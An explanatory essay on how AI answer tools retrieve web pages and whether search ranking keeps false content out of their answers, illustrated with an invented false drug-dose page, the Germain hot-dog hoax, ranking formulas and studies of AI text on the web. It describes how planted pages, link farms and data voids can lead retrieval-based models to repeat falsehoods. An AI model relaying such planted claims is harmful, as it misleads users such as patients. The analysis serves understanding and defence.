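# Cheap AI-generated text, web search and the filtering of false content

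## How a web page becomes part of an AI answer

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It can answer questions from that training alone, but those answers leave out anything published after its makers gathered the text, and they are less reliable on subjects that few documents cover. AI companies have therefore connected their models to web search. Answer tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's ordinary results) search the web in response to a question and write an answer from what they find.

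The quality of the answer then depends on the pages. Anyone can publish a web page, and language models have made fluent pages very cheap to write. Whether a wrong page ends up in an answer depends on a chain of separate systems, which engineers built mostly to find relevant pages and keep out spam. (Pages also reach models by a separate route, as training data.)

### Retrieval-augmented generation

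The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A system fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers also call this "grounding" the model. One of the fuller public accounts of how commercial products do this comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google, in which executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple and Perplexity testified. According to the remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Microsoft's chatbot writes a query, sends it to the Bing search engine and works from the results. The court found that grounded models still produce invented facts, but less often, and that they can cover events that happened after their training.

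A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers. According to *In Search of Better Search* in Communications of the ACM, models have no intrinsic way to determine that a piece of text is accurate, whether they retrieved it or were trained on it.

A lot depends on where the documents come from. In a closed collection, someone has chosen every document. A hospital, for example, might restrict a model to a few hundred leaflets that its pharmacists have approved. Such a collection can still contain mistakes, and *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that work by slipping bad documents into it. But someone is responsible for what goes into a closed collection, which isn't true of the open web. Some systems use both kinds of source. *TechRAG* (2026), a research system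 for technical literature, searches academic sources for most questions and uses web search for questions about current events.

### One false page, step by step

Suppose someone registers a new domain and publishes a page about a heart drug, titled "What is the maximum daily dose?" The page gives the maximum as 200 milligrams, while the official leaflet gives it as 20. The drug, the site and the numbers are invented, but real pages take the same route into AI answers.

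A search engine first has to find the page. There is no central register of the web, so the engine uses a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links. Google's crawler discovers new addresses through links on known pages and through lists that site owners submit, according to the company's guide to how Search works. The crawler does not fetch everything it discovers. The dose page could be missed because nobody links to it, though its owner can improve the odds by submitting the address.

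The engine then indexes the page, which means analyzing it and storing it in a searchable database. Google groups near-identical pages and keeps one to represent each group. The court found that Google also scores pages and tries to leave out those full of spam. A page that is left out can't appear in Google's AI features either. Under Google's 2026 guide to those features, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet (the short extract under a search result). A crude copy of many other pages might well be left out at this stage. The dose page is original, tidy and free of advertising, so a spam check has little to detect.

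Then a user asks the question, and the answer tool rewrites it. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured the data that ChatGPT's website streamed for up to 80 questions and four versions of the product. In the two versions they studied most closely, none of the searches they could observe repeated the user's wording exactly. The three quick versions averaged fewer than three searches per answer. A slower "Thinking" version averaged about twelve, over about three rounds, and more than half of its later searches were limited to a named website. That limit could exclude the dose page, because a search of a medicines regulator's site cannot return it. How often this helps is unclear, because the researchers had only 30 questions for that version and did not establish that the extra searches improved the answers.

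The index is too large for the engine to examine every page closely, so it starts with first-stage retrieval, a fast, rough selection of candidates that share words or meaning with the query. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research environment that simulates the whole process, uses keyword search for this step and scores passages instead of whole pages, so one closely matching paragraph can get a page selected. The dose page could be missed if the rewritten query uses different terms, but a wrong number won't exclude it, because 20 and 200 match a question about the maximum dose equally well.

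A slower component, the ranker, then puts the shortlist in order. It uses signals such as links from other sites and estimates of quality, so a new website is weakest at this stage. In some measurements, position matters a great deal. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface, which lists the pages that each search returned. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. At those rates, the dose page would rarely be cited if the ranker put it fifteenth.

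On ChatGPT's own website, citation rates seem to fall less steeply with rank. Jiang and colleagues found that candidates beyond fifteenth position still had citation rates of 24.0% and 19.0% in the two main versions. Part of the difference may arise because they also count supporting pages attached to a cited source as cited. Even so, a low rank is probably weaker protection than one would expect from the first set of numbers. Chance also affects which pages appear. When the researchers ran each question 20 times, between 41% and 45% of the candidate pages turned up in only one run. The dose page might therefore appear for one patient but not the next, and a single test of the tool could easily miss it.

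Systems differ in what they give the model to read. Perplexity's witness told the court that its system retrieves snippets, ranks them and has a language model combine them, while an Apple executive described a model that goes through all of the top ten links. A snippet may contain only the sentence that gives a drug's dose, without the parts of the page that would show a careful reader that no pharmacist had signed it. Pages with long snippets seem more likely to be cited. In the ChatGPT recordings, about one in six snippets from cited pages had 500 characters or more, compared with fewer than one in fifty from uncited pages, although length may only reflect some other factor.

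If the official leaflet is also in the model's input, the model has two conflicting figures. It may give the regulator's figure, report the conflict, decline to give a number, or still repeat 200.

The last step is the written answer with its citations. ChatGPT's own search had returned all 22,315 addresses that it cited in Chen and Koudas's test, so anything that keeps a page out of retrieval also keeps it out of the citations. Once a page is cited, only the reader can still reject it, by following the link and seeing an unknown website. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain argues that people no longer click through as they did with ordinary search results and take the answer at face value.

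### Written by AI, low in quality, false

The example would be the same whether a person or an AI wrote the dose page. A page can be AI-written, low-quality or wrong without being either of the other two, although the three often occur together and are easy to confuse.

AI-generated text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. It can be accurate and useful, as when a pharmacist has a model rewrite the official leaflet in plain English and then checks every figure. Google's guide allows pages of this sort if they meet the standards that apply to everyone. Its spam policy forbids mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

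A low-quality page offers its reader little. If a freelancer stretches the correct dose over 900 words, with an advertisement after every paragraph, the page is poor even though a human wrote it and the number is right. Businesses built on such pages are older than language models. In the 2000s, content farms commissioned articles by the thousand, some for $3.50 apiece, to match whatever people typed into search engines, and Google changed its rankings in 2011 to push such sites down. Spammers were manipulating search engines well before that, and by 2000 researchers called the effort to stop them adversarial information retrieval.

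False content is text whose central factual claims are wrong, regardless of who or what wrote it or whether anyone meant to deceive. Wei and colleagues also leave intent out of their definition of misinformation, but they include text that is merely misleading. A well-edited hospital handbook with a misplaced decimal point is false in this sense, even though it is neither AI-generated nor low in quality. In another example, Germain wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. He told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours.

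Confusing these properties leads to bad filters. A detector of AI-generated text would flag the pharmacist's page and pass both Germain's article and the handbook. A quality filter would remove the freelancer's correct dose and might well keep a polished page with the wrong one. Similarly, figures on how much of the web is AI-generated do not measure how much of it is false.

### Two versions of the claim

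The claim that retrieval systems cannot rely on search engines to remove false content may mean only that ranking lets some false pages through. It may also mean, more strongly, that ranking adds no useful protection, so a false page is about as likely to reach the model as if the tool picked relevant pages at random.

The weak form needs only examples, and Germain's article is one. Simple arithmetic also supports it. Suppose ranking works well and only 1% of the pages it passes on are false. If a tool retrieves 26 pages and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%. The model may ignore that page, but a tool that retrieves many pages will eventually retrieve false ones, even with a good ranker.

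Testing the strong form requires comparing the pages that enter the ranker with the pages it returns. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages about the heart drug give a wrong dose. A random draw of ten would contain one wrong page on average. If the ranker's top ten also contain one on average, it has not reduced exposure to wrong doses. If a wrong page appears in only one top-ten list out of ten, the ranker has cut exposure tenfold, and the strong form is false even though the weak form is still true.

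The hot dog hoax is weak evidence about that comparison. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the ranker had no correct page to put on top, whereas the false dose has to compete with official leaflets. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival hoax with herself as champion, and its failure is more informative. Germain guesses that his version had more support, including his own BBC article, which repeated the story while explaining that it was untrue. If he is right, the systems did distinguish between the two pages, but by a measure of support unrelated to whether a contest took place.

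AI tools may not search the web the way Google's public search engine does. Google says its AI features are rooted in its core ranking and quality systems, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2025 that Google grounded its Gemini models with FastSearch, a quicker system that retrieves fewer documents and gives lower-quality results than full Search. OpenAI had begun building its own index because it was unhappy with the quality of outside search suppliers. In Chen and Koudas's test, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, although about half came from websites that did appear there. The test put commercial questions to a small model, and results may differ for medical questions, but evidence that Google's public results are clean can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT. Search specialists told Germain that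 the tricks now working on AI tools would not have fooled ordinary search engines. If they are right, the problem lies partly in how the tools search and what they do with the results.

If only the weak form holds, developers can keep web search and add checks after it. How many checks they need depends on the stakes. A tenfold cut in exposure may be enough for restaurant tips but far too little for the dose of a heart drug. If the strong form holds, a high rank is no reason to trust a page, and a tool that answers medical questions would do better with a closed collection.

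## What false text costs to produce and how much AI text is on the web

The owner of the invented dose page has to pay for text, a domain name and hosting. The text was usually the largest of these costs before language models, and it is now the smallest.

### The price of an article

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 700-word article comes to roughly 930 tokens. OpenAI multiplies the tokens that go into the model (the instructions) and the tokens that come out (the article) by separate rates and adds the results. Its small model GPT-5.6 Luna costs 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens since a price cut in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). With 200 tokens of instructions, the article costs

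(200 × $0.20 + 930 × $1.20) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0012

or a little over a tenth of a cent. One dollar buys about 860 articles.

Actual costs are somewhat higher because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some companies, including Google, bill that reasoning as output. If Luna used 3,000 tokens for reasoning, the article would cost about half a cent. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026. The same job would cost about a cent and a half at those rates, and about three cents when they double in January.

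The digital marketing agency Graphite reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that companies spend hundreds of dollars to have people write such content. A $200 fee would buy about 170,000 articles from Luna. Even the $3.50 that content farms paid for some articles in the 2000s would buy 3,000.

The comparison is a little unfair to the human, whose fee may cover research and checking. Anyone who wants the article to be true still has to pay for that work when AI writes the text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 50 people each checked factual claims from five web pages, which took 41 minutes on average, or about eight minutes a page. At $10 an hour, checking a page costs about $1.40, more than a thousand times the price of generating it with Luna. Publishers who don't care whether the article is true avoid this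 expense, so cheap text helps liars and careless publishers more than honest ones.

Domain names and hosting now cost more than the text on a site. At ordinary retail prices, say $12 a year for a domain and $5 a month for basic hosting, a site with 500 articles costs about 58 cents to write and $72 a year to keep online. Someone with many sites can put them all on one hosting account or use free hosting. Domain names are harder to save money on, and a thousand of them would cost $12,000 a year at the same price. A site owner therefore loses more when a search engine drops a whole domain than when it drops single pages, which the owner can replace for about a tenth of a cent each.

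A language model can't give a page a reputation. That requires links from other websites and readers who know the site, which usually take years to get. The two hot dog hoaxes probably took about the same effort to write, but only the one supported by a BBC article took hold.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report on how language models might change covert propaganda campaigns, makes a similar distinction. It divides the process into four stages: someone builds a model, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches people, and people come to believe it. Lower token prices make access cheap but do little to help the text reach people or convince them. Answer tools may change that, because a page doesn't need readers of its own if ChatGPT finds it and repeats it to someone who already trusts ChatGPT.

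### Four measurements of AI text

Despite the low cost of AI text, four recent measurements of its share of the web are all far below an earlier forecast. In 2022 the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The four measurements also differ a good deal from one another.

All four studies rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) took the largest sample in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drawing it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Graphite also used Common Crawl, as did *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, a US research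 institute. Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive, another large collection of saved pages.

| Study | Pages in the sample | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026, with at least 500 characters of main text | Any page with AI-generated or AI-edited text, after correction for detector errors | About 24% in August 2026 |
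| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages of every kind, January 2021 to July 2026 | A detector score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) | 10% in July 2026; 35% of pages with a date after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | One English page per newly archived website, August 2022 to May 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and listicles with dates from January 2020 to March 2026 | Mostly AI-generated text | 49.9% in early 2026 |

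Much of the spread in the estimates comes from old pages. Few pages already online in 2021 can contain AI text, so they lower any figure for the whole web. In the single snapshot that Bestvater and colleagues studied, the figure was 10% for all pages but 35% for those dated after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second figure relies on publication dates in the pages' code. Only 10% to 15% of pages have one, and the Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

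AI writing also seems to be more common in articles than on other pages. Bestvater and colleagues included forums, homepages and category pages, which Graphite left out. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between the studies to such differences in the samples. Dolezal and colleagues used only one page per site, which probably raises their figure too, because a hairdresser's five-page website then counts as much as a newspaper with a million pages, and small sites contain more AI text.

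The studies treat detector errors differently as well. Suppose a share *p* of pages contains AI text, and a detector finds a fraction *s* of those pages but wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest. It then flags a share of

*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)

of all pages. Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on a standard test set of English AI text, and it found 72% of it. It also flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when almost no such text existed. With those two rates, a web with 1% AI text would appear to have 5%, and a web with 30% would appear to have 25%. An uncorrected figure can therefore be too high in the early years and too low later.

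Visokay and colleagues estimated *p* from the flags, using error rates that vary by language and kind of page. Their estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The real uncertainty is wider. The estimate ranged from 22.3% to 24.2% when they changed the model's assumptions in plausible ways, and it rose to 27.7% when they assumed that the detectors' error rates had stayed the same since 2021, though that assumption fitted the data much worse. Their second detector was almost uninformative on real web pages, so the result depends mostly on one detector. "About a quarter" is a fair reading, but the estimate isn't precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

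For pages in English only, Visokay and colleagues still estimate 32.8%, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found in the same archive a month earlier, with a detector from the same family. The results differ partly because Visokay's team dropped pages with little text, such as login screens and menus, which make up a large part of the archive. They calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if these were included. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. The detector settings may account for some of the remaining difference. On pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% in the Pew study and 4.5% in the other, which suggests that Visokay's team had set it to flag text more readily. Nobody seems to have fully reconciled the two results.

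The agreement between studies also calls for some caution because all four used products from one company, Pangram. The two that arrived at 35% for recent pages both used its detectors. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's free and commercial models tend to miss the same texts, so one isn't much of a check on the other. Graphite provides somewhat more independent support because it also ran detectors from two other companies, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and got a similar trend from each.

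None of the four shares separates pages written entirely by a model from pages that a person drafted and a model polished. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing. Graphite did not test how well its detectors work on AI drafts that a person has rewritten, though many careful publishers may work this way.

### A plateau and an acceleration

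The trends seem to conflict. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles rose to 36% in ChatGPT's first year and 48% by the end of its second, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

Part of the rise would happen even if the mix of new pages never changed. If half of all new pages contain AI text and only a tenth of existing pages do, each month's new pages raise the overall share. But that rise should slow as the overall share approaches one half, and it has accelerated instead, so something else must be contributing. People may be publishing more pages in total, using AI for shop listings and company pages that Graphite excludes, or rewriting pages that were already online. The published figures don't show which.

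Graphite guesses that the plateau occurred because publishers discovered that AI articles do poorly in search. If so, search ranking discourages mass production as well as hiding the articles. But this is only a guess from a company that sells marketing services. Some publishers may also have switched to methods that the detectors miss.

### Whether the web has become less accurate

None of these shares measures false content. Dolezal and colleagues looked for a rise in false claims as AI text spread and did not find one, although most of the US adults they surveyed believed it was happening.

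To test this, they used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. The 50 checkers searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. The researchers then compared each month's share of refuted claims with the amount of AI text in that month's sample. If AI text were making the web less accurate, months with more of it should have had a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, was slightly negative at −0.19. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 27% of the time.

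The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026) reported that the fact-checkers had found the information itself "was not wrong". The study can't support a conclusion that strong, mainly because it was small. Fifty people were assigned five pages each, but about a fifth of the claims went to more than one person, so the 250 assignments covered only around 200 different pages. That is about six pages and at most 30 claims for each of the 33 monthly samples. With so few claims, chance alone can move a month's error rate by several percentage points.

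Suppose that 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false, and 10% of those on AI pages. As AI text grew from nothing to 35% of new sites, the overall error rate would have risen from 5% to 6.75%. By a rough calculation, this test had about one chance in ten of detecting that change. If half the claims on AI pages were false, the overall rate would have risen above 20%, and the test would very probably have detected it. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very high error rate on AI pages, but it doesn't show whether they are moderately less accurate than others.

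A direct comparison of AI and human pages would have been more informative. Dolezal and colleagues compared their tone, and AI pages scored about twice as positive, but they did not compare accuracy. They also had some claims checked twice to see how often the checkers agreed, but did not report the result.

A claim counted as false only if a checker found evidence against it, so this definition of an error leaves out some falsehoods. Dolezal told the news site 404 Media, in an interview quoted by The Star, that AI might still be adding claims that nobody can verify. Germain's hot dog contest could easily have been one of these, because a checker who searched for it would have found no record either way.

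The number of false pages can grow even if the error rate stays constant. If publishers put out twice as many pages and the same proportion are wrong, there are twice as many wrong pages. An average over random pages is also a poor guide to accuracy on the particular questions where someone has a reason to lie. The false dose page would not visibly change a monthly error rate, but it could still be among the first results when a patient asks about that drug.

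### Where the AI text is

AI text is spread unevenly over the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised in the 1990s. A domain scores highly if many others link to it, and a link from a high-scoring domain counts for more. The score can be pictured as the share of time that someone clicking links at random forever would spend on a domain.

The researchers divided the domains into six tiers by score. The top tier has about 900 domains, or one in every 100,000, and includes WordPress.org, Yahoo, Harvard and the European Union. The lowest tier contains the bottom 90% of domains. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest, and the share was higher in each successive tier.

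The gap between tiers barely changed, at 11.1% against 26.7%, when Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of languages, lengths and domain endings. This adjustment matters because some kinds of pages, such as English pages and long ones, have more AI text than others. The two lowest tiers together hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021.

Estimates are also higher for .com pages than for .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com and about 6% for .edu and .gov, while Bestvater and colleagues estimate about 9% and about 1%.

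Cost may explain part of this. Universities and newspapers already employ people who write, but a small business may never have been able to afford a copywriter. The lower tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. If such businesses use a model to write their pages, the text may be bland, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be false.

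The result is mildly encouraging for search ranking. If a ranker drew only on the top tier, 11.6% of its pages would contain AI text, about half the rate for the web as a whole. That is a much smaller reduction than the tenfold cut in the earlier example of a ranker that works well, and AI text is a poor stand-in for false text. Each page also takes the tier of its domain, so an unknown author's post on a large publishing platform counts as top-tier. Real rankers use many signals besides links and match pages to a particular query, so they may do better or worse.

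The dose page would start in the lowest tier because nobody links to a new domain. An accurate page about the same drug on a pharmacist's new website would start there too, so link scores would not rank either page above the other.

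## What search ranking measures

Besides links, search engines rank a page by its words, clicks, date and the site it comes from, because software can measure these far more easily than accuracy. Each signal protects readers from false content only to the extent that false pages score worse on it than accurate pages do.

### Matching words and meaning

The simplest signal is whether a page contains the words of the query. The standard formula for this is BM25, which grew out of research at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. Many retrieval systems still use it to pick their first candidates. For each query word *t*, it computes

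IDF(*t*) × *f* ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* ÷ *A*))

and adds up the results. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs on the page, *L* is the page's length in words, and *A* is the average length in the collection. The constants *k* and *b* are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor, inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of *N* pages, *n* of which contain the word, it is

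IDF(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

BM25 estimates a page's relevance from the search words it contains, which are easy to add. Someone selling shirts could get a page to rank highly for "movie" in early search engines by repeating the word thousands of times. BM25 limits this trick because each repetition adds less to the score. On a page of average length, one mention of a word gives 45% of the most that word can contribute, ten mentions give 89%, and a hundred give 99%. Google also forbids keyword stuffing, the practice of filling a page with repeated search terms. A subtler approach is to publish a separate, readable page for every likely wording of a question. Each page used to require paying a writer, but AI can now generate one for about a tenth of a cent.

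Word matching misses pages that put the same idea in other words, so search engines also match meaning. Google describes an AI system called neural matching that compares the concepts in a query with those on a page. Systems of this type commonly turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If **u** is the list for the query and **v** the list for the page, a common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

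**u** · **v** ÷ (|**u**| |**v**|)

A page of bare keywords tends to score poorly on such a measure. Producing a page that matched well used to require someone who could write sensibly about the subject, but a language model produces sensible text by default.

### A wrong dose with the same score

Suppose a correct leaflet for a painkiller contains the sentence "The maximum dose is 500 mg." A second page is identical except that the figure is 5,000 mg. A patient searches for the drug's name and the words "maximum dose".

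Each query word occurs equally often on the two pages, so *f* is the same. The pages have the same number of words, so *L* is the same. *N*, *n* and *A* describe the whole collection, so they are the same too. The two scores are therefore equal. The same reasoning applies to 20 and 200 milligrams of the invented heart drug, or to any other figure that the query doesn't mention.

Some software splits "5,000" at the comma, which makes the false page one word longer. On a 700-word page of average length, a query word that appears four times would then contribute about 0.025% less to the page's score.

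BM25 favors the false page if the query contains the wrong figure. In a collection of a million pages, of which 10,000 contain "dose" and 100 contain "5,000", the weights of the two words are about 4.6 and 9.2. Four mentions of "dose" add 3.5 points to the score of a page of average length, while a single mention of "5,000" adds 4.2. A patient who has seen the wrong figure and searches for it to check it may find the false page above a correct leaflet that never mentions 5,000.

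A search engine might drop one of the two pages as a near-duplicate because their text is so similar, regardless of which figure is right. A language model can also easily reword the false page so that it no longer looks like a duplicate.

The proof doesn't carry over exactly to embeddings, because the system converts the figure along with the rest of the text, and a different figure produces a slightly different list of numbers for the page. But developers usually train these systems to place questions near passages that answer them, and "The maximum dose is 5,000 mg" looks as much like an answer as the correct sentence does. So there is no general reason to expect the change to lower the false page's score.

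### Links and the reputation of sites

PageRank rests on the assumption that people mostly link to pages they think are good. The score of a page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*) ÷ *N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*) ÷ *C*(*q*)

The sum runs over all pages *q* that link to *p*, *C*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each page divides most of its score among the pages it links to. No pages link to the dose page, so it gets only the first term, 0.15 ÷ *N*, which is 15% of the average score.

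In this original form, the score is easy to inflate. The owner could publish 1,000 filler pages that each link only to the dose page. Each would add 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ *N* to the dose page's score, and together they would raise it to about 128 times the average. The text for those pages would cost around $1.20 at the prices of OpenAI's small Luna model. Cheap text would have wrecked the original PageRank, but spammers with networks of linked sites had already forced search engines to improve on it.

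TrustRank, an improvement from 2004, gives the first term of the formula only to trusted sites that people choose by hand. Every other page starts at zero, so a thousand filler pages have no score to pass on until a page with a positive score links to them. Google appears to use a similar idea. Hobo Web, the website of a consultant in search engine optimization (SEO, the business of getting pages to rank higher), has summarized evidence from the US antitrust trial. According to its summary, Google's score for the quality of a site uses PageRank and the site's distance, in links, from trusted "seed" sites. Google confirms only that PageRank has changed a great deal and remains one of its core systems.

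When text is cheap, the expensive part of ranking well is getting a link from an established site. Some people buy these links or trade free products for them, which Google forbids when the aim is to affect rankings. Others buy an expired domain that still has its old links. Google's example is casino pages on a domain that once belonged to an elementary school. Cheap text lowers only the cost of the articles that surround a bought link, which may be one reason AI text is rarest on well-linked domains. A link doesn't show that a page is accurate, because people also link to pages that are funny, popular or infuriating.

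Google applies reputation to whole sites as well, generally presuming that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This is sensible when a hospital publishes advice on a new drug, since the page can rank well before anybody has linked to it, but it also creates a market for space on respected sites. Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a site hosts mainly so that the content can benefit from the site's ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. The policy applies whether or not the content is true, and the penalties now depend on the searcher's location. Google's staff may penalize the pages by hand outside the European Economic Area, but inside it Google may only rank them separately from the rest of the site.

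### Clicks, dates and spam

A search engine can also learn from what people do with its results. In one well-known method, a searcher who skips the first result and opens the third supplies a training example: for this query, the third page should score higher. If **x**₁ and **x**₃ list the measured signals of those two pages, the software looks for weights **w** such that

**w** · **x**₃ > **w** · **x**₁

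and does the same for a huge number of other pairs. According to Hobo Web, testimony at the trial described a Google system, Navboost, that adjusts rankings with 13 months of aggregated clicks. It distinguishes good clicks from bad ones and records which result held a searcher's attention last and longest.

Search engines treat clicks as a sign that searchers are satisfied. Searchers can usually tell whether a page is readable and on the right subject, but someone looking up a maximum dose doesn't know the answer and may be satisfied with a well-presented but false page. Faking clicks on a large scale takes people or bots that pass for many different searchers, and Google forbids automated queries. Cheap AI-generated text does little to make this easier, although it lets a publisher test many titles. Clicks could also become a weaker signal if people read AI answers instead of opening pages,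 because search engines would have fewer clicks to learn from.

Google favors newer pages when searchers would expect them, for example after an earthquake or when a film has just come out. A recent date suggests that the information is current, but a publisher can easily change the date. Publishing a steady supply of new articles used to require staff, but a language model can now write one on any event within minutes, before anyone has established what happened.

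Spam classifiers approximate a judgment about a publisher's methods. Google's automated systems, including one called SpamBrain, look for violations of its spam policies, and staff sometimes review sites by hand. Offending pages may rank lower or disappear from results. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies on "scaled content abuse", expired domains and site reputation. The first, which is still in force, prohibits mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, however the publisher makes them. Google warns site owners that using AI to produce many pages without adding value may break this rule.

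Spammers used to have to either copy text, which was cheap but left duplicates for software to find, or pay for original writing. Language models make original wording cheap, so a classifier has to rely more on patterns across a site, such as thousands of thin pages appearing at once. This can work well against a large content farm, but not against a single page that gives a false dose. Google's spam policies do cover some falsehoods, mainly scams such as fake customer-service numbers, and Google says its systems try to keep those out of the results. In May 2026 it also made explicit that all its spam policies apply to AI answers in Search, as PPC Land reported in *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

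### How accuracy can still affect a ranking

The calculation with the two doses shows only that word matching gives no protection against a changed figure. A small company that searches its own files with BM25 alone would have no defense at this step, but a web search engine also uses other information to rank pages.

Some of what search ranking measures depends indirectly on accuracy. Pharmacists, regulators and patient groups link to a drug's official leaflet and have little reason to link to a page that gives a dose ten times too high. Readers who know the drug will leave that page quickly, and people may complain about it or publish corrections. A ranker can measure these reactions from people who know the dose, and so push the false page down without checking the dose itself. This protection should be strongest on subjects that many competent people write about.

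A ranker can also be a language model that reads the query and the page together. Such a model was trained on a lot of text about common drugs, so it may give a low score to a page that lists 5,000 mg, which conflicts with that text. If it reads ten candidate pages at once, it can also compare them and find that nine list 500 mg. Whether it does either depends on what its developers trained or instructed it to reward. A model that scores pages only for relevance may rank the page with the wrong dose first. Background knowledge from training is also least useful for a drug that came out last month.

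### Data voids

For some queries, nobody has left any such traces. A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes first fills the results. Ranking is weak here because there are so few pages to choose from. If an answer tool reads the top ten results and only six pages match the query, all six reach the model however they are ranked. The engine could refuse to return poor pages, but it can't replace them with good ones if nobody has written any.

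A new claim often has little competition in search results. Suppose someone publishes an invented story about a recall of the heart drug. No other page combines the drug's name with the word "recall", so the story is the best match for a search on both. It has no links or clicks, but neither does any competing page, and a ranking preference for recent pages helps it. The regulator can't deny the recall until it hears the rumor, and a journalist has to reach the regulator before publishing a rebuttal. Meanwhile, the author can have a language model write twenty versions for different sites, so the false story may seem to have several sources by the time a correction appears.

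A search engine could rank all new pages low, but that would also bury true reports of a recall. Reputation is more useful because a site has it before the news breaks. A notice on the regulator's website can rank highly as soon as it appears, but the regulator has to write it first.

Voids also form around unusual wording. The search for "5,000 mg" is one example, since there is no reason for accurate leaflets to mention that figure. Answer tools that rewrite questions could ease or worsen the problem. Replacing an odd phrase with ordinary medical terms may turn up the official leaflet, but a very specific query may match only the page where the claim was invented.

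### Google's case for its rankings

Google defends against false content mainly by judging sources, which is more practical than checking every claim in an index of hundreds of billions of pages. It describes several systems that rank authoritative pages and good journalism higher and poor content lower. For searches about some personal emergencies, including poisoning, it also displays hotlines and material from trusted organizations. A patient who searches after taking too much of a drug might therefore see a poison hotline, whatever the ordinary results contain.

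Human raters test whether the rankings work. Google has about 16,000 of them on contract, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google says they often compare two sets of results for the same query, one from the current system and one from a proposed change. No single rating changes a page's ranking, but Google uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work and to give those systems examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Raters can therefore influence the ranking of pages they never see. If they keep preferring results that put hospitals above anonymous sites, Google has evidence for a change that does so everywhere.

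The raters' manual is stricter about health than about most subjects. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) asks for medical results that are "high quality, authoritative, and trustworthy", but asks only that results for cute animal pictures be adorable. It gives special treatment to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which include health and money. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022) reports that Google has since 2022 focused the category on topics that need a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm. Its *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that the September 2025 edition clarified these rules and added examples for rating AI Overviews.

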